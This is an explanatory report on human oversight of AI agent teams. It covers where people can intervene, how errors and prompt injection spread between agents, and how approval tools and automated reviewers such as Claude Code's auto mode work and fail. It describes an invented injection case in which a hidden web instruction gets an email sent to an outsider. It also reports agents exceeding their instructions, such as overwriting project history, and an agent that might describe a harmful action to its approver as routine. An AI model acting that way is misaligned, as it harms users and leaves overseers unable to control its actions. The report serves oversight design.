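# Human oversight of AI agent teams: where people can step in and how well it works

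## Agent teams and the points where a person can step in

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling software tools, such as a web search, a code interpreter or an email account. In an agent team, several agents divide a task and coordinate by exchanging messages. Developers already offer such teams for web research and programming. Human oversight means that a person reviews, corrects, stops or overrides the agents while they work. People oversee agent teams both to get correct results and to prevent harmful actions, and a check that helps with one may not help with the other.

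### From one agent to a team

"Agent" has no standard definition. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, compare two leading companies' definitions. OpenAI writes of systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition focuses on the model directing its own process and use of tools. Anthropic's is more useful for thinking about oversight because it identifies the process in which a person would intervene. *Trustworthy agents in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) describes this process as a loop in which the agent plans, acts, observes the result, adjusts, and repeats until it finishes or needs a person.

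*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) defines the agent loop formally. At each step, the language model maps a history h, which starts with the task, to the next tool call, a = π(h). The tool returns an observation o, and the software appends the pair (a, o) to h. A single-agent system runs one such loop. A team runs several and also needs a communication topology, which sets who can message whom. In a centralised team, messages go through an orchestrator, the agent that plans the work, assigns it to the others and collects their results. Anthropic's research product works this way, with a lead agent that sends out search agents in parallel, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*.

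In an invented example, a purchasing manager wants a report comparing three packaging suppliers emailed to two colleagues. The orchestrator splits the job among three agents: a web researcher, which looks up prices and delivery times; a coder, which works out the yearly cost of each supplier; and a mail sender, which writes and sends the report. No agent sees everything. The researcher may read forty web pages, but the coder gets only one paragraph about them. Kim and colleagues consider compressing context into messages an unavoidable drawback of teamwork.

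The messages agents send each other are ordinary text. In the test set-up of *Mind Viruses* (2026), a study of ideas that spread between agents, the software puts another agent's message, labelled with the sender's name, into the receiving agent's prompt at the start of its turn. The message then becomes part of the history that shapes every later step. The software can also keep a trace, a record of plans, messages, tool calls and results that a person can read.

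### How one bad message travels

Suppose the researcher opens an old price list and reports supplier B as the cheapest. The orchestrator copies the price into its brief, the coder bases a calculation on it, and the mail sender recommends B. Every agent after the researcher has done its job properly. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, count an agent as having adopted a false claim if its output implies the claim or depends on it. By that test the coder has adopted the old price even if its cost chart never shows the figure, so a person who searches the trace for that price could miss the chart's error.

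Xie and colleagues model the claim's spread as a contagion. In each round, every agent that holds the claim has probability β of passing it to a given colleague. If k colleagues hold it, an agent that does not yet hold it adopts it with probability 1 − (1 − β)^k. For teams in which every agent messages every other, they fitted β = 0.37, so the chance of convincing a colleague in a given round is 37% with one carrier and about 75% with three. The formula assumes for simplicity that the attempts are independent, and it leaves out recovery, which the full model represents with a separate decay rate.

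An error can spread much further when it starts at the orchestrator. In two frameworks, a false claim planted at the orchestrator reached every agent, whereas one planted at a worker reached 9.7% of agents in one framework and 15.9% in the other. But an orchestrator can also catch other agents' mistakes. Kim and colleagues, who ran teams without any human involvement, found that errors in the trace multiplied 17.2 times when agents worked in isolation and 4.4 times when an orchestrator checked the work before combining it.

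Many errors never reach a team's final answer. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, ran question-answering teams of open Qwen models twice on the same questions, with and without a planted factual error. Average accuracy fell by 16 to 27 percentage points when all the agents received the error, but only by about 2 to 4 points when one agent did. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) distinguishes three outcomes: the next agent passes the error on, corrects it, or receives a correct answer and replaces it with a wrong one. The third outcome is a concern for anyone who plans to correct a team by typing into it, because a person's correction also reaches the agents as text and the next agent can get it wrong.

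Prompt injection, which is text in a web page, file or message that an agent wrongly treats as an instruction, spreads through the same channel. In a submission to the US standards institute NIST, Anthropic (2026) points out that when the text is planted in material the agent reads during a task, the user never sees it and the agent has no reliable way to tell it from legitimate content. For example, one supplier's page might contain a hidden instruction to email out a copy of any comparison. The researcher could do little with this on its own because it has no email account. But if its summary lists the instruction as a step to complete, the mail sender receives it from another agent on its team.

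### Eight points in the supplier job

An intervention point is a moment when a person can review, correct, stop or override the team's work. The supplier job has eight intervention points. In *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, Zhu and Cai (2026) describe the positions a person can hold, from setting the goal to investigating an incident, and stress that each comes with different information, delay and workload.

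| Intervention point | What the manager sees | What she can still change | What the check costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Her own request | Everything, including who may receive email | A few minutes, and some foresight |
| Plan | The orchestrator's steps and who does them | Sources, order of work, division of labour | One careful reading, more if she edits |
| Message between agents | The researcher's summary on its way to the coder | A claim, before other agents build on it | Comparing each summary with its sources |
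| Tool call | One action with its details, such as an email's recipients | That action | A pause for every request |
| Checkpoint | The finished cost calculation | The work so far, at the price of redoing it | The team waits while she checks |
| Interruption | The trace as it grows | Whatever the team has not yet done | Constant attention, and half-finished work |
| Final result | The report | Whether anyone relies on it | Checking the report again from outside |
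| Later audit | The whole trace and its consequences | Permissions and instructions for the next job | Possibly hours of reading |

Neither the old price nor the injected request exists when the manager sets the goal, but she can already limit the damage by allowing email only to her two colleagues, provided the mail software enforces the limit. Reviewing the plan won't reveal the old price, because the plan will just contain a line such as "collect current prices", which is what she wanted. Zhu and Cai make the general point that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch a wrong detail further down. Anthropic nonetheless favours plan review for long tasks, arguing that users sometimes tune out repeated requests and mostly want to exercise judgement over strategy. Editing a plan well is also hard. *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026) reports a user study in which better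 editing tools made the work feel easier but did not improve the final plans, and attributes the lack of improvement to the labour of checking that each edit fits with the rest.

The old price first becomes visible in the researcher's message. Fixing it then takes the least work, but the number looks like any other, so the manager has to open the source to notice the error. When Xie and colleagues varied the time of a correction, the team had produced 1.0 rounds of contaminated work by step 2 and 3.9 rounds by step 6. Those figures measure how much there was to clean up, not whether the cleanup worked. A checkpoint, meaning a scheduled pause at which a person confirms that the work so far is correct, would catch the price only after the calculation, when the coder would have to redo its part.

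The tool call is the decisive point for stopping the injected request. An approval prompt pauses an agent until a person allows or refuses one action. If the mail sender has to wait for one, the manager sees three recipients where she expected two. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests deciding which actions need approval based on their reversibility, scope, cost and novelty, and on the agent's confidence that it has understood the user. Under this rule, sending email always needs approval, while searching the web generally does not. That is sensible, though in this job the injected text came in through the web search. The rule relies on catching the consequences of bad material and does not try to keep it out.

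After the email is sent, the manager can read the report and disown it, but she cannot recall the copy that left the company. Zhu and Cai call a request that arrives after an irreversible act "notification rather than control". An audit can still find the page that carried the injected line, and the manager can then narrow the mail sender's permissions for the next job. Zou, Huang and colleagues (2025) write in their survey, *LLM-Based Human-Agent Collaboration and Interaction Systems*, that feedback after a task disrupts nothing and has no effect on the task just completed.

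### Consent and watching

"Human in the loop" covers two arrangements. In one, the team needs a person's consent and waits for it before acting. In the other, the team acts while a person watches and may interrupt. The easiest way to tell them apart is by what happens if the person does nothing. An email, for example, stays unsent in the first arrangement and goes out in the second.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, distinguish an approver from an observer. The approver signs off on consequential actions and helps when the agent gets stuck. The observer can read the activity log but can intervene only with an emergency off-switch, which ends all the work at once. Many real arrangements fall between the two, since a person who is watching can often pause a team and redirect it. A team also doesn't have to ask about everything. *Externalization in LLM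 Agents* (2026) lists approval before an action, review after it, and escalation, in which the agent runs freely until a risk signal, such as sensitive data or low confidence, makes it hand the decision to a person.

For an irreversible action, requiring a person's approval is a stronger safeguard than having them watch, provided they read the request. Feng and colleagues list meaningless rubber-stamping as an open problem for approvers, and approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes from answering many prompts, is a reason to expect it. Approval also makes the team wait, and Anthropic argues that if every action needs it, much of the efficiency disappears and the person might as well do the job directly. Watching doesn't delay the team, but an observer who looks away for a minute may miss an important email. Teams are also harder to watch than a single agent because their work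 doesn't appear as a single thread of actions.

### Credibility and security

Credibility here means the team's results are correct and deserve the confidence placed in them. Security means the team avoids harmful or unauthorised actions, including when someone attacks it.

If the manager only corrects the old price at the checkpoint, she serves the aim of credibility, but the outsider still gets the report, now with the right prices. If she refuses the third recipient but never checks the figures, she prevents the leak, but her two colleagues choose the wrong supplier. The aims can also conflict. Cutting the researcher off from the open web would block most injected text but would probably make the comparison worse.

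Security failures can happen without an attacker. Anthropic's submission gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete "all emails from the last month and all emails from a specific person". The user means only the emails that meet both conditions, but the agent deletes those that meet either. The agent stays within its permissions, and no malicious text is involved, so a filter for injected instructions would find nothing. A person shown the number of emails about to be deleted might well have hesitated.

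### What an evaluation has to measure

An approval button is no evidence that oversight works. Zhu and Cai want evaluations to measure detection, the quality of the intervention, time, mental load and whether the system recovered. Suppose agents propose N actions, d of them dangerous, and a reviewer catches a share c of the dangerous actions and wrongly refuses a share f of the good ones. The reviewer stops c × d dangerous actions, lets (1 − c) × d through, and refuses f × (N − d) good ones.

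Suppose a team proposes 1,000 actions, of which 5 are dangerous, and a reviewer catches 60% of the dangerous ones while wrongly refusing 2% of the rest. On average, the reviewer stops 3 dangerous actions, lets 2 through and refuses about 20 good ones, so only about one refusal in eight is justified. If the catches are independent, the chance of stopping all five dangerous actions is 0.6^5, or about 8%. At ten seconds per decision, the review takes nearly three hours.

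Catch rate alone would therefore mislead, since a reviewer who refused everything would score 100%. Where the prompts appear can matter as much as who answers them. If a rule sent only the 100 riskiest actions to the same reviewer, and all five dangerous ones were among them, the reviewer would still stop 3 but would refuse only about 2 good actions and finish in 17 minutes. If the rule overlooked one of the five, the expected number stopped would drop to 2.4. None of these counts reflects severity. Missing a leaked price list and a deleted mailbox would be worse than missing a duplicate email and a badly named file, but either pair would count as two misses.

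The last step is to compare the outcome with that of the same run without the person. If a mail filter would have blocked two of the three actions the reviewer stopped, only one counts as the reviewer's contribution. To be credible, the comparison must also count work the person spoiled. Someone who repairs ten wrong reports in a hundred but introduces errors into four good ones leaves six more correct reports than before. Feng and colleagues propose an evaluation that begins with the agent working alone and adds human involvement step by step until the agent reaches a set success rate. That would show how much help a system needs but would reveal less about whether a particular reviewer is effective. Testing a reviewer also requires known errors in the work. Yu and colleagues, whose paired runs are a useful model for this test, caution against scoring only the final answer, because runs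 with quite different histories of adopting and correcting an error can end with the same score.

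## How existing systems build in human review

Most agent products give people some control over what agents do, but much less over what agents tell each other. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 59 academic papers, 21 production systems and 26 security plugins as of April 2026. The production systems include programming agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, general assistants such as ChatGPT and Manus, and frameworks for building agents, such as LangChain. The survey covers all the ways a person takes part in a security decision, even just by stating the task, and sorts them into five categories.

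| Category | What the person does | Systems (of 21) | Papers (of 59) | Plugins (of 26) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope limits | Sets which files, tools, websites or accounts the agents can reach | 16 | 4 | 6 |
| Runtime approval | Answers approval prompts | 15 | 5 | 4 |
| Written policies | Writes rules for what the agents may do | 14 | 13 | 8 |
| Trust labels | Marks data, tools or agents as trusted or untrusted | 0 | 8 | 0 |
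| Automated checks against user intent | States the task, which a program then compares with the agents' actions | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The manager in the supplier job sets a scope limit when she allows email only to her two colleagues. Such a limit is easier to get around when an application's own blocklist enforces it than when an operating-system sandbox or a separate virtual machine does, and many products stack two or three of these layers. Scope limits also reduce approval prompts, because a product can let commands run freely inside a sandbox and ask only when one would reach outside it. Wang and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that this cut prompts in Claude Code by 84%. However, the limits tend to loosen with use, because each click on "always allow" widens them and people rarely narrow them again.

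Runtime approval usually covers one command at a time. Many approval prompts show only the raw command, and the default prompts in ChatGPT and Manus show even less. The person can usually answer yes, no, or yes to all such requests from now on. LangChain also lets the person edit an action's details before approving it. Devin, a programming agent, asks the person to approve its plan and later the finished code.

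Written policies range from rules that a separate program enforces to plain-language notes that the agent reads at the start of a session. Wang and colleagues found that 5 of the 14 policy layers in production relied on the agent to comply. Such layers offer weak protection against prompt injection because the same model receives both the rule and the injected instructions as text.

Trust labels and intent checks are the two categories with no products. With trust labels, the manager could mark the open web as untrusted, and the software would then prevent text from a web page from determining who receives an email. With an intent check, a second model would judge whether emailing a stranger serves the task the manager typed in. Only the definition of trust labels mentions communication channels.

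Wang and colleagues counted a system towards a category if it shipped at least one mechanism of that kind. They relied on public documentation, engineering blogs, system cards and incident reports. Two researchers independently coded a fifth of the material and agreed on the categories. One of them coded the rest, and the other spot-checked it. The counts therefore show which kinds of mechanism systems offer, but not how often people use them or whether they work.

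The detailed list of written policies has 14 production entries but covers only 11 systems, because three entries are for Claude Code and two are for Cursor. Wang and colleagues' table lists as many papers on written policies as on trust labels and intent checks combined, even though they describe those two as the categories academics study most.

### Changing messages and plans

The research tool AGDebugger gives a person the most direct access to agents' messages. For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) began by interviewing five Microsoft developers who had built agent teams. After a failed run, the developers had to read a text file of 50 to 100 or more messages, and they had to restart the whole job to test a fix.

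AGDebugger works with teams built in AutoGen, a Microsoft framework in which every message passes through one central queue. The user can pause the queue, release messages one at a time, and send a new message to one agent or to all. Before an agent processes a message, AGDebugger saves every agent's state. If the user later edits that message, AGDebugger restores the saved state, puts the edited version in the queue and resumes the run from there. It keeps the original run as a separate branch for comparison. The manager could use this to correct the old price in the researcher's summary and have the coder recalculate, without repeating the research.

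AGDebugger restores a team's earlier state only approximately. For an agent that browses the web, it saves the address and the position on the page but not everything running on the site. It also can't undo effects outside the team, such as a sent email, so Epperson and colleagues recommend separate safeguards for such effects.

The user study of AGDebugger used a real five-agent team and two web-research questions that the team consistently got wrong, one of which asked how many at-bats a certain New York Yankees player had in 1977. The failed runs contained 71 and 90 messages. Six people with experience of language models first tried to diagnose the failures, using AGDebugger for one run and a version without resets for the other. They had 15 minutes per run and spent about 10 of them reading before they tried an edit. They described the errors equally well with both versions, although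 five of the six preferred the full tool.

Eight other people then got a list of the errors already found and half an hour to steer one of the runs to the right answer. Two succeeded. The eight made 24 edits, of which 14 made an instruction more specific, five simplified an instruction, and five changed the plan. Some reasonable edits failed because the user didn't know how the agents worked. For example, the web agent could handle only one task per instruction, so telling it to visit three websites failed.

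Both people who succeeded had edited messages near the start of the run. Epperson and colleagues suggest that a late edit may have little effect because the model still has all the earlier, unedited messages in its context. That fits with the earlier finding that delay leaves more contaminated work to clean up, but two successes are weak evidence. The study also does not establish whether the same edits would work again, since a model's output varies from run to run. It does show that being able to change any message does not ensure success, even for technically experienced people who already know what went wrong.

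*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), also from Microsoft, is meant for people who use agents rather than build them, and it directs their attention to the plan instead of individual messages. It treats the user as a team member to whom the orchestrator can assign work. Without the user, the team did about as well on two benchmarks as the autonomous team it was adapted from.

A job in Magentic-UI starts with joint planning. If the request is unclear, the orchestrator asks a question. It then writes a plan that lists each step's title, details and responsible agent. The user can edit the steps directly, ask for changes in a message or request a new plan, and the team doesn't start until the user accepts one. If the orchestrator later decides the plan has to change, it needs the user's approval again.

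While the team works, the user can watch the browser, pause the agents and take over the page, for example to pick a different seat on a shuttle bus. The user then hands control back and tells the agents what has changed. The orchestrator can also ask the user for help, but its instructions are to try the other agents first. Mozannar and colleagues chose the wording of those instructions through informal testing, because they had no data on when an interruption is worthwhile.

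Consequential actions go through an "action guard". Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so it triggers an approval prompt, while scrolling never does. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible, so a language model decides whether each click needs approval. If the mail sender worked through a webmail page, pressing "send" would be a button click, and the model would decide whether to ask the manager about the third recipient.

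When the team finishes, the user can go through its actions step by step or ask follow-up questions. Asking questions is quicker but is a weaker check, because the team doesn't search again if it can answer from what it has already collected. A question about supplier B's price could just bring back the old figure. The step-by-step record is more useful here, but the interface collapses completed steps, so the manager has to open the relevant one.

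### Deciding who answers a request

Both Microsoft tools put the decision to whoever is at the screen. In a company, that may be the wrong person to approve a payment or the release of data. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, propose handling approval in a service that all of a company's agents share, instead of in each application. Developers would specify separately when to ask, whom to ask, what kind of answer is needed and which channel to use.

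An agent that reaches a decision covered by the rules sends the service a request with the proposed action, the relevant facts and the criteria for approval. The service first checks whether a person is needed, and if not, it can return an automatic decision. Otherwise it looks up who holds the right role and contacts them, for instance by Slack or email. The person may have to approve or reject the action, or may be able to add a correction. The agent either keeps checking for the result or gives the service an address to send it to. The result records whether a person or an automated process made the decision.

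For the supplier job, a company could have the service send any email meant for an outside address to the company's compliance officer for approval first. The company could change that rule for every team at once, and a single log would record all the decisions. This is a sensible way to organise approval, but Cheng and Cheng present the design without a user study or any other test, and two parts of it look risky.

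The first is that the service lets the calling agent supply the facts and criteria. If the team has already mistaken the injected recipient for part of the task, it could send the compliance officer a request that describes the email as routine. The service can also fetch the facts from company systems, which would be safer. The second is the suggestion that similar actions may no longer need a person's review after repeated approvals. That may be true, but an approver who has stopped reading the requests would also leave a record of repeated approvals.

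In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. Auto mode gives most of these decisions to an automated reviewer, a model that allows or blocks the agent's actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives approval fatigue as the reason for the change and describes how the reviewer works.

The user's rules apply first, so any action the user has forbidden stays blocked, but auto mode suspends very broad permissions, such as one that allows any shell command. The software then allows actions that only read information and most edits inside the project folder. Nearly everything else goes to the reviewer, which receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't receive the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or the text that tools return, which might contain injected instructions.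 A separate program scans that text and adds a warning for the agent if the text looks like an attack.

The review has two stages. In the first, the model gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, where the model reasons before deciding. If it still blocks the action, the agent gets the reason and looks for another way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Once the user approves the action, auto mode resumes.

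That fallback requires a person to be available. In Anthropic's original description, automated runs stopped when they reached either limit. The current documentation, Anthropic's *permission modes*, says that if such a run can't ask a person, the action stays blocked but the agent keeps working.

Anthropic tested the two stages together on 10,000 tool calls from its own staff's work and found that they wrongly blocked 0.4%. They missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside. At the first two rates, they would stop about 4 of the 5 dangerous actions in the earlier example of 1,000 actions and refuse about 4 good ones. But the sample of 52 is small and includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out harmful actions that nobody noticed.

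In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Judging whether an action is within what the user asked for is very close to the survey's category of automated intent checks, so the survey's count of zero was probably out of date by April.

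Auto mode reached most users within a few months. The Prompt Shelf's *Claude Code Auto Mode* (2026) dates its release to 24 March 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced it as a research preview for the Team plan, with business and developer access to follow within days. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would use it from 14 August unless the user had chosen otherwise. Enterprise customers still had to switch it on. The evidence cited for the change included a test in which auto mode blocked far more dangerous commands than paid testers did.

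On 22 October, Anthropic added that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on those three plans the following week. It is now also the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in a terminal or VS Code on every plan, except for organisations using Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy rules. Users can return to manual approval, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. By default, an action that the reviewer accepts now goes ahead if the user does nothing, whereas in manual mode it would have waited for approval.

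### When a subagent needs permission

In a team, the agent that needs approval is often not the one the user is talking to. Claude Code's main agent can act as an orchestrator and start subagents, which work on part of the task and report back. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that a subagent normally uses the main conversation's permission mode. In manual mode, the subagent asks the user to approve its actions, unless its developer gave it a different setting.

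If the main conversation is in auto mode, the subagent is too, regardless of its own settings. So the manager couldn't put only the mail sender in manual mode and leave the rest of the team in auto mode. She could, however, write a rule that requires approval before any email goes out. Anthropic's documentation says that such rules still force a prompt in auto mode and that subagents' actions go through the same sequence of checks.

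Subagents running in the background may be harder to supervise. *Agents*, an unofficial guide that may describe an older version, reports that they get their permissions before they start and that Claude Code refuses anything else without prompting the user. This is safer than allowing the action, but the user may not find out until later that part of the job failed. Anthropic's overview of background sessions also doesn't list subagents and other team members separately, so someone supervising several teams sees one row for each session. Magentic-UI's session list also marks which session needs the user's input. Cheng and Cheng's service could send the request to wherever the right person is working, which would help most with jobs that run for hours.

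Auto mode also applies extra checks when agents hand work to each other. The reviewer examines a subagent's task before the subagent starts, because the main agent's instruction then takes the place of the user's message, and anything in it would look as if the user had authorised it. The reviewer then checks the subagent's actions as it works, and reviews its work and final report before the main agent reads the report. A report that fails this last check still reaches the main agent, but with a warning attached.

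Anthropic has since added a check that screens direct messages between agents before they are delivered. The default rules allow messages between agents working in the same multi-agent session, so most ordinary messages between teammates should pass.

### Control over actions and control over messages

The four designs give a person quite different things to change, and only AGDebugger lets someone rewrite what one agent has told another.

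| Design | What a person can change | Messages between agents | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGDebugger | Any message, or an agent's settings, followed by a rerun from that point | The person can read, edit and add them | A running team continues |
| Magentic-UI | The plan, the browser page, and whether a guarded action goes ahead | The person follows updates and sends new instructions | The team waits for the plan and for guarded actions |
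| Approval service | The decision sent for review, sometimes with a correction | Covered only if developers make a message a reason to ask | The agent waits for a decision |
| Auto mode | Rules and boundaries, and blocked actions after the fact | An automated reviewer checks them for danger | Actions the reviewer allows go ahead |

AGDebugger offers the most direct way to correct the old price, because the manager can change the figure before the coder uses it. She has to find it first, though, and the study's participants spent most of their time reading. In Magentic-UI, she could pause the team and tell it which price to use, but she would rely on the orchestrator to pass the correction on accurately. The approval service would help only if someone had decided in advance that prices need confirming.

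Auto mode would probably approve the outdated price. Its reviewer checks messages for dangerous content, and an outdated price doesn't count as dangerous. The reviewer also doesn't receive the web page the price came from, so it can't check the number. Withholding tool results makes the reviewer harder to attack but also less able to notice factual errors.

The injected email is easier to stop with designs that control actions. Auto mode could block it because it sends company information to someone the manager never named, and Magentic-UI or the approval service could ask a person to review it. With AGDebugger, the manager could stop it only if they happened to be stepping through the messages at the time.

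## Mathematical models of when to ask a person

Mozannar and colleagues used informal testing to decide how readily Magentic-UI's orchestrator should ask for help. Other researchers have tried to calculate this instead. Frequent checks take up a person's time, but late checks leave more work to redo, so the best balance depends on how often agents fail, how long a check takes and how much rework results from finding a failure late.

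### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, calculate a schedule of checks for one agent working through a fixed list of steps. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on jobs such as planning a trip and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. Most first checked whether the result was right. If it wasn't, they went through the steps in order until they found the first error, then told the agent how to correct it. The agent then redid that step and everything after it.

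The model gives each step m a probability p_m of succeeding, provided that everything before it is right. Once a step fails, all later work counts as wrong until someone fixes the error. Suppose the person has confirmed the work up to step i. The chance that it is still right after step j is

P(i,j) = p_{i+1} × … × p_j

and the chance that the first error comes at step m is

F(i,m) = p_{i+1} × … × p_{m−1} × (1 − p_m).

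T[i,j] is the expected time needed to finish the job correctly from step i if the next check comes after step j:

T[i,j] = c_j + P(i,j) · V(j) + Σ F(i,m) · [D(i,m) + f_m + R(m,j) + V(m−1)]

The sum runs over every step m from i+1 to j. The person always spends c_j on the check. If the work is right, the process continues from step j, and V(j) is the expected time from there under the best remaining schedule. If the first error was at step m, the person spends D(i,m) inspecting steps i+1 to m and f_m explaining the correction. The agent spends R(m,j) redoing steps m to j, and the process resumes from m−1, the last step known to be right. The formula omits the agent's first pass through the steps, which takes the same time under any schedule.

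An algorithm works out the schedule backwards from the last step, N. Nothing remains after N, so V(N) = 0. The algorithm then finds the expected remaining time from step N−1, then from N−2, and so on, comparing every possible next check and keeping the one that gives the shortest time. V(i) appears on both sides of the equation because an error in the next step sends the person back to step i, but simple algebra solves for it. Zhou and colleagues drop the correction time f_m at this stage because someone has to fix every error wherever the checks fall, so it doesn't affect the choice.

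Four assumptions matter most here. The steps run one after another, so an early error spoils all later work. Each step has a known chance of success, which stays the same on a retry. A person who checks the work always judges it correctly. After finding a problem, the person searches forward from the last confirmed step, one step at a time.

### A two-step plan by hand

Take a plan with two steps, collecting prices and then calculating costs, each with the same probability p of success. Let every confirmation, inspection and redone step take one unit of time. From the end of step one, only the final check remains:

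V(1) = 1 + (1 − p)(1 + 1 + V(1)), so V(1) = (3 − 2p)/p

That gives 1.75 units at 80% success and 4 units at 50%. The two possible schedules from the start are:

Check after step one: T[0,1] = 1 + p · V(1) + (1 − p)(2 + V(0))

Check only at the end: T[0,2] = 1 + (1 − p)(3 + V(0)) + p(1 − p)(3 + V(1))

At 80% success per step, checking only at the end takes 2.95 units and checking after step one takes 3.39. The second figure assumes that if step one fails, the person switches to checking only at the end for the next attempt. Checking after step one on every attempt would take 3.5 units. At 50% success per step, checking after step one takes 8 units, less than the 8.25 for checking only at the end.

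If step one is right, which happens with probability p, the early check adds one confirmation. If step one is wrong, the early check saves redoing one step. If step one is right and step two is wrong, it saves inspecting step one during diagnosis. The early check therefore saves more work than it adds when (1 − p) + p(1 − p) is greater than p, which is true when each step's chance of success is below about 62%.

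In the paper's five-step example, the success rates are 70%, 70%, 90%, 85% and 85%, and each action again takes one unit. The recursion puts a check after step two and another at the end, for an expected 7.51 units. Checking only at the end would take 9.68, and checking after every step 8.96. The schedule also adapts to what the person finds. If step one turns out right and step two wrong, the next check moves to step three. (The paper's description of this example appears to number the starting points one too high.)

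The ideal number of checks falls quickly as agents improve. Zhou and colleagues simulated a 16-step image-editing job in which a confirmation took 10 seconds, inspecting a step took 3 seconds and redoing one took 10. When each step had a 70% chance of success or less, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step. At 99%, it had only the final check. When four steps in the middle were made less reliable than the rest, the checks clustered there.

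### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited images and played Overcooked, a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with checks scheduled by the model and once with a check only at the end. The simulation fixed the agent's speed and the position of its error, so both versions of a task posed the same problem. The errors came from real agent failures, such as not replacing an item that was out of stock.

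Compared with a single check at the end, the model's schedule cut the average time to finish a task from 264.70 seconds to 228.86 (13.54%), and 39 of the 48 participants preferred it. People made more checks, but each was 38% quicker because there was less to look at. Almost all of the saving came from tasks with early errors, which people finished about 29% sooner. Tasks with errors in the middle took about 2% less time, and those with late errors took 4.5% longer.

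The saving might be smaller in ordinary use. The three pairs of runs behind the 13.54% figure all contained an error, and each person's one error-free run had no matching run to compare it with. At the model's success rates of 87.5% to 93% per step, roughly a third of runs would contain no error, and in those the extra checks can only add time. The study also didn't compare the schedule with any other way of adding checks. Zhou and colleagues did so in simulation, placing varying numbers of checks at random. The model's schedule was only slightly quicker than the best random one, which used the same number of checks. When all the steps are about equally reliable, the number of checks therefore seems to matter much more than their exact placement.

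### When checks get harder

The main version of the model uses a fixed time for each check. *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking* (Luo and Ding, 2026) instead accounts for the fact that reviewing a report takes more effort after its ninth section than after its first. The paper assumes that the agent's expected error grows with the number of steps since the last check, and that a review removes only part of it. Luo and Ding prove that the gaps between checks should never shrink if the number of checks is fixed and reviewing takes more effort as the work gets longer. If reading took no effort, the gaps would be almost equal.

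Their experiments gave a single agent ten-step jobs with three checks, and language models served as both reviewer and judge. For ten web pages, checks after steps 1, 3 and 6 led to an average quality score of 7.74 out of 10. Checks after steps 2, 5 and 8 led to a score of 7.56 and required 50% more reviewing. With standard errors of about 0.2, the two scores are too close to separate, so the early schedule's advantage is that it needs less reviewing. Checks after steps 7, 8 and 9 required the most reviewing and led to a score of 6.58, compared with 4.36 for no review.

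Luo and Ding's proof assumes that errors build up in the same way after every check. But in the supplier job, the riskiest action is the email at the end, which early checks would not cover. Luo and Ding do suggest using the last check on the finished work, which would help if it happened before the email was sent. Zhou and colleagues' model is more flexible on this point because each step has its own success rate.

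Neither model accounts for reviewers getting worse as they do more reviews. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a set number of reviews. After that, the catch rate drops by two percentage points with each further review until it reaches 20%. The test set contained 125 actions by coding agents, and an automated guard scored each one for risk. When the reviewer could handle 50 actions before tiring, 39% of the dangerous actions got through if all 125 were sent for review, compared with 22% if only the riskiest 72% were sent. With a capacity of 10, the best share to send was 64%, but more than half of the dangerous actions still got through.

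Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The test set is also unusual because two-thirds of its actions count as dangerous, so the percentages don't indicate how many prompts a real product should show. But unlike the time-based schedules, the simulation accounts for the fact that an unnecessary prompt can use up attention that a later, more important one needs.

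### Spending a limited number of minutes

In a team, someone also has to decide which agent should get a person's attention. *A Flexible Multi-Agent LLM-Human Framework for Fast Human Validated Tool Building* (Daull, Bellot and colleagues, 2025) proposes a rule for a real four-agent team that builds programs for drafting scientific documents. One agent proposes a tool, a second writes the code, a third checks it and a fourth files it in a library. A person can step in before or after any agent's turn.

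Each possible intervention i has a predicted benefit S_i and takes t_i of the person's time. X_i is 1 if the person steps in and 0 if not. The rule picks the interventions that give the largest total benefit, Σ S_i X_i, while keeping the total time, Σ t_i X_i, within the person's available time. Daull and colleagues explain that the team should ask only if the benefit outweighs the cost and the agent's chance of success is below a minimum acceptable level. Their printed formula reverses the second condition, which may be a slip or may describe when an agent can work alone.

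Suppose the manager has ten minutes for checks. Checking the researcher's prices would take six minutes and save an expected 20 minutes of rework. Checking the coder's formula would take four and save 12, and checking the draft email would take five and save eight. The best choice is to check the prices and the formula, which takes exactly ten minutes. Now suppose the manager doesn't check agents that are right at least 90% of the time, and the coder is right 95% of the time. The manager then skips the formula and checks only the prices, because there isn't time to check the email too.

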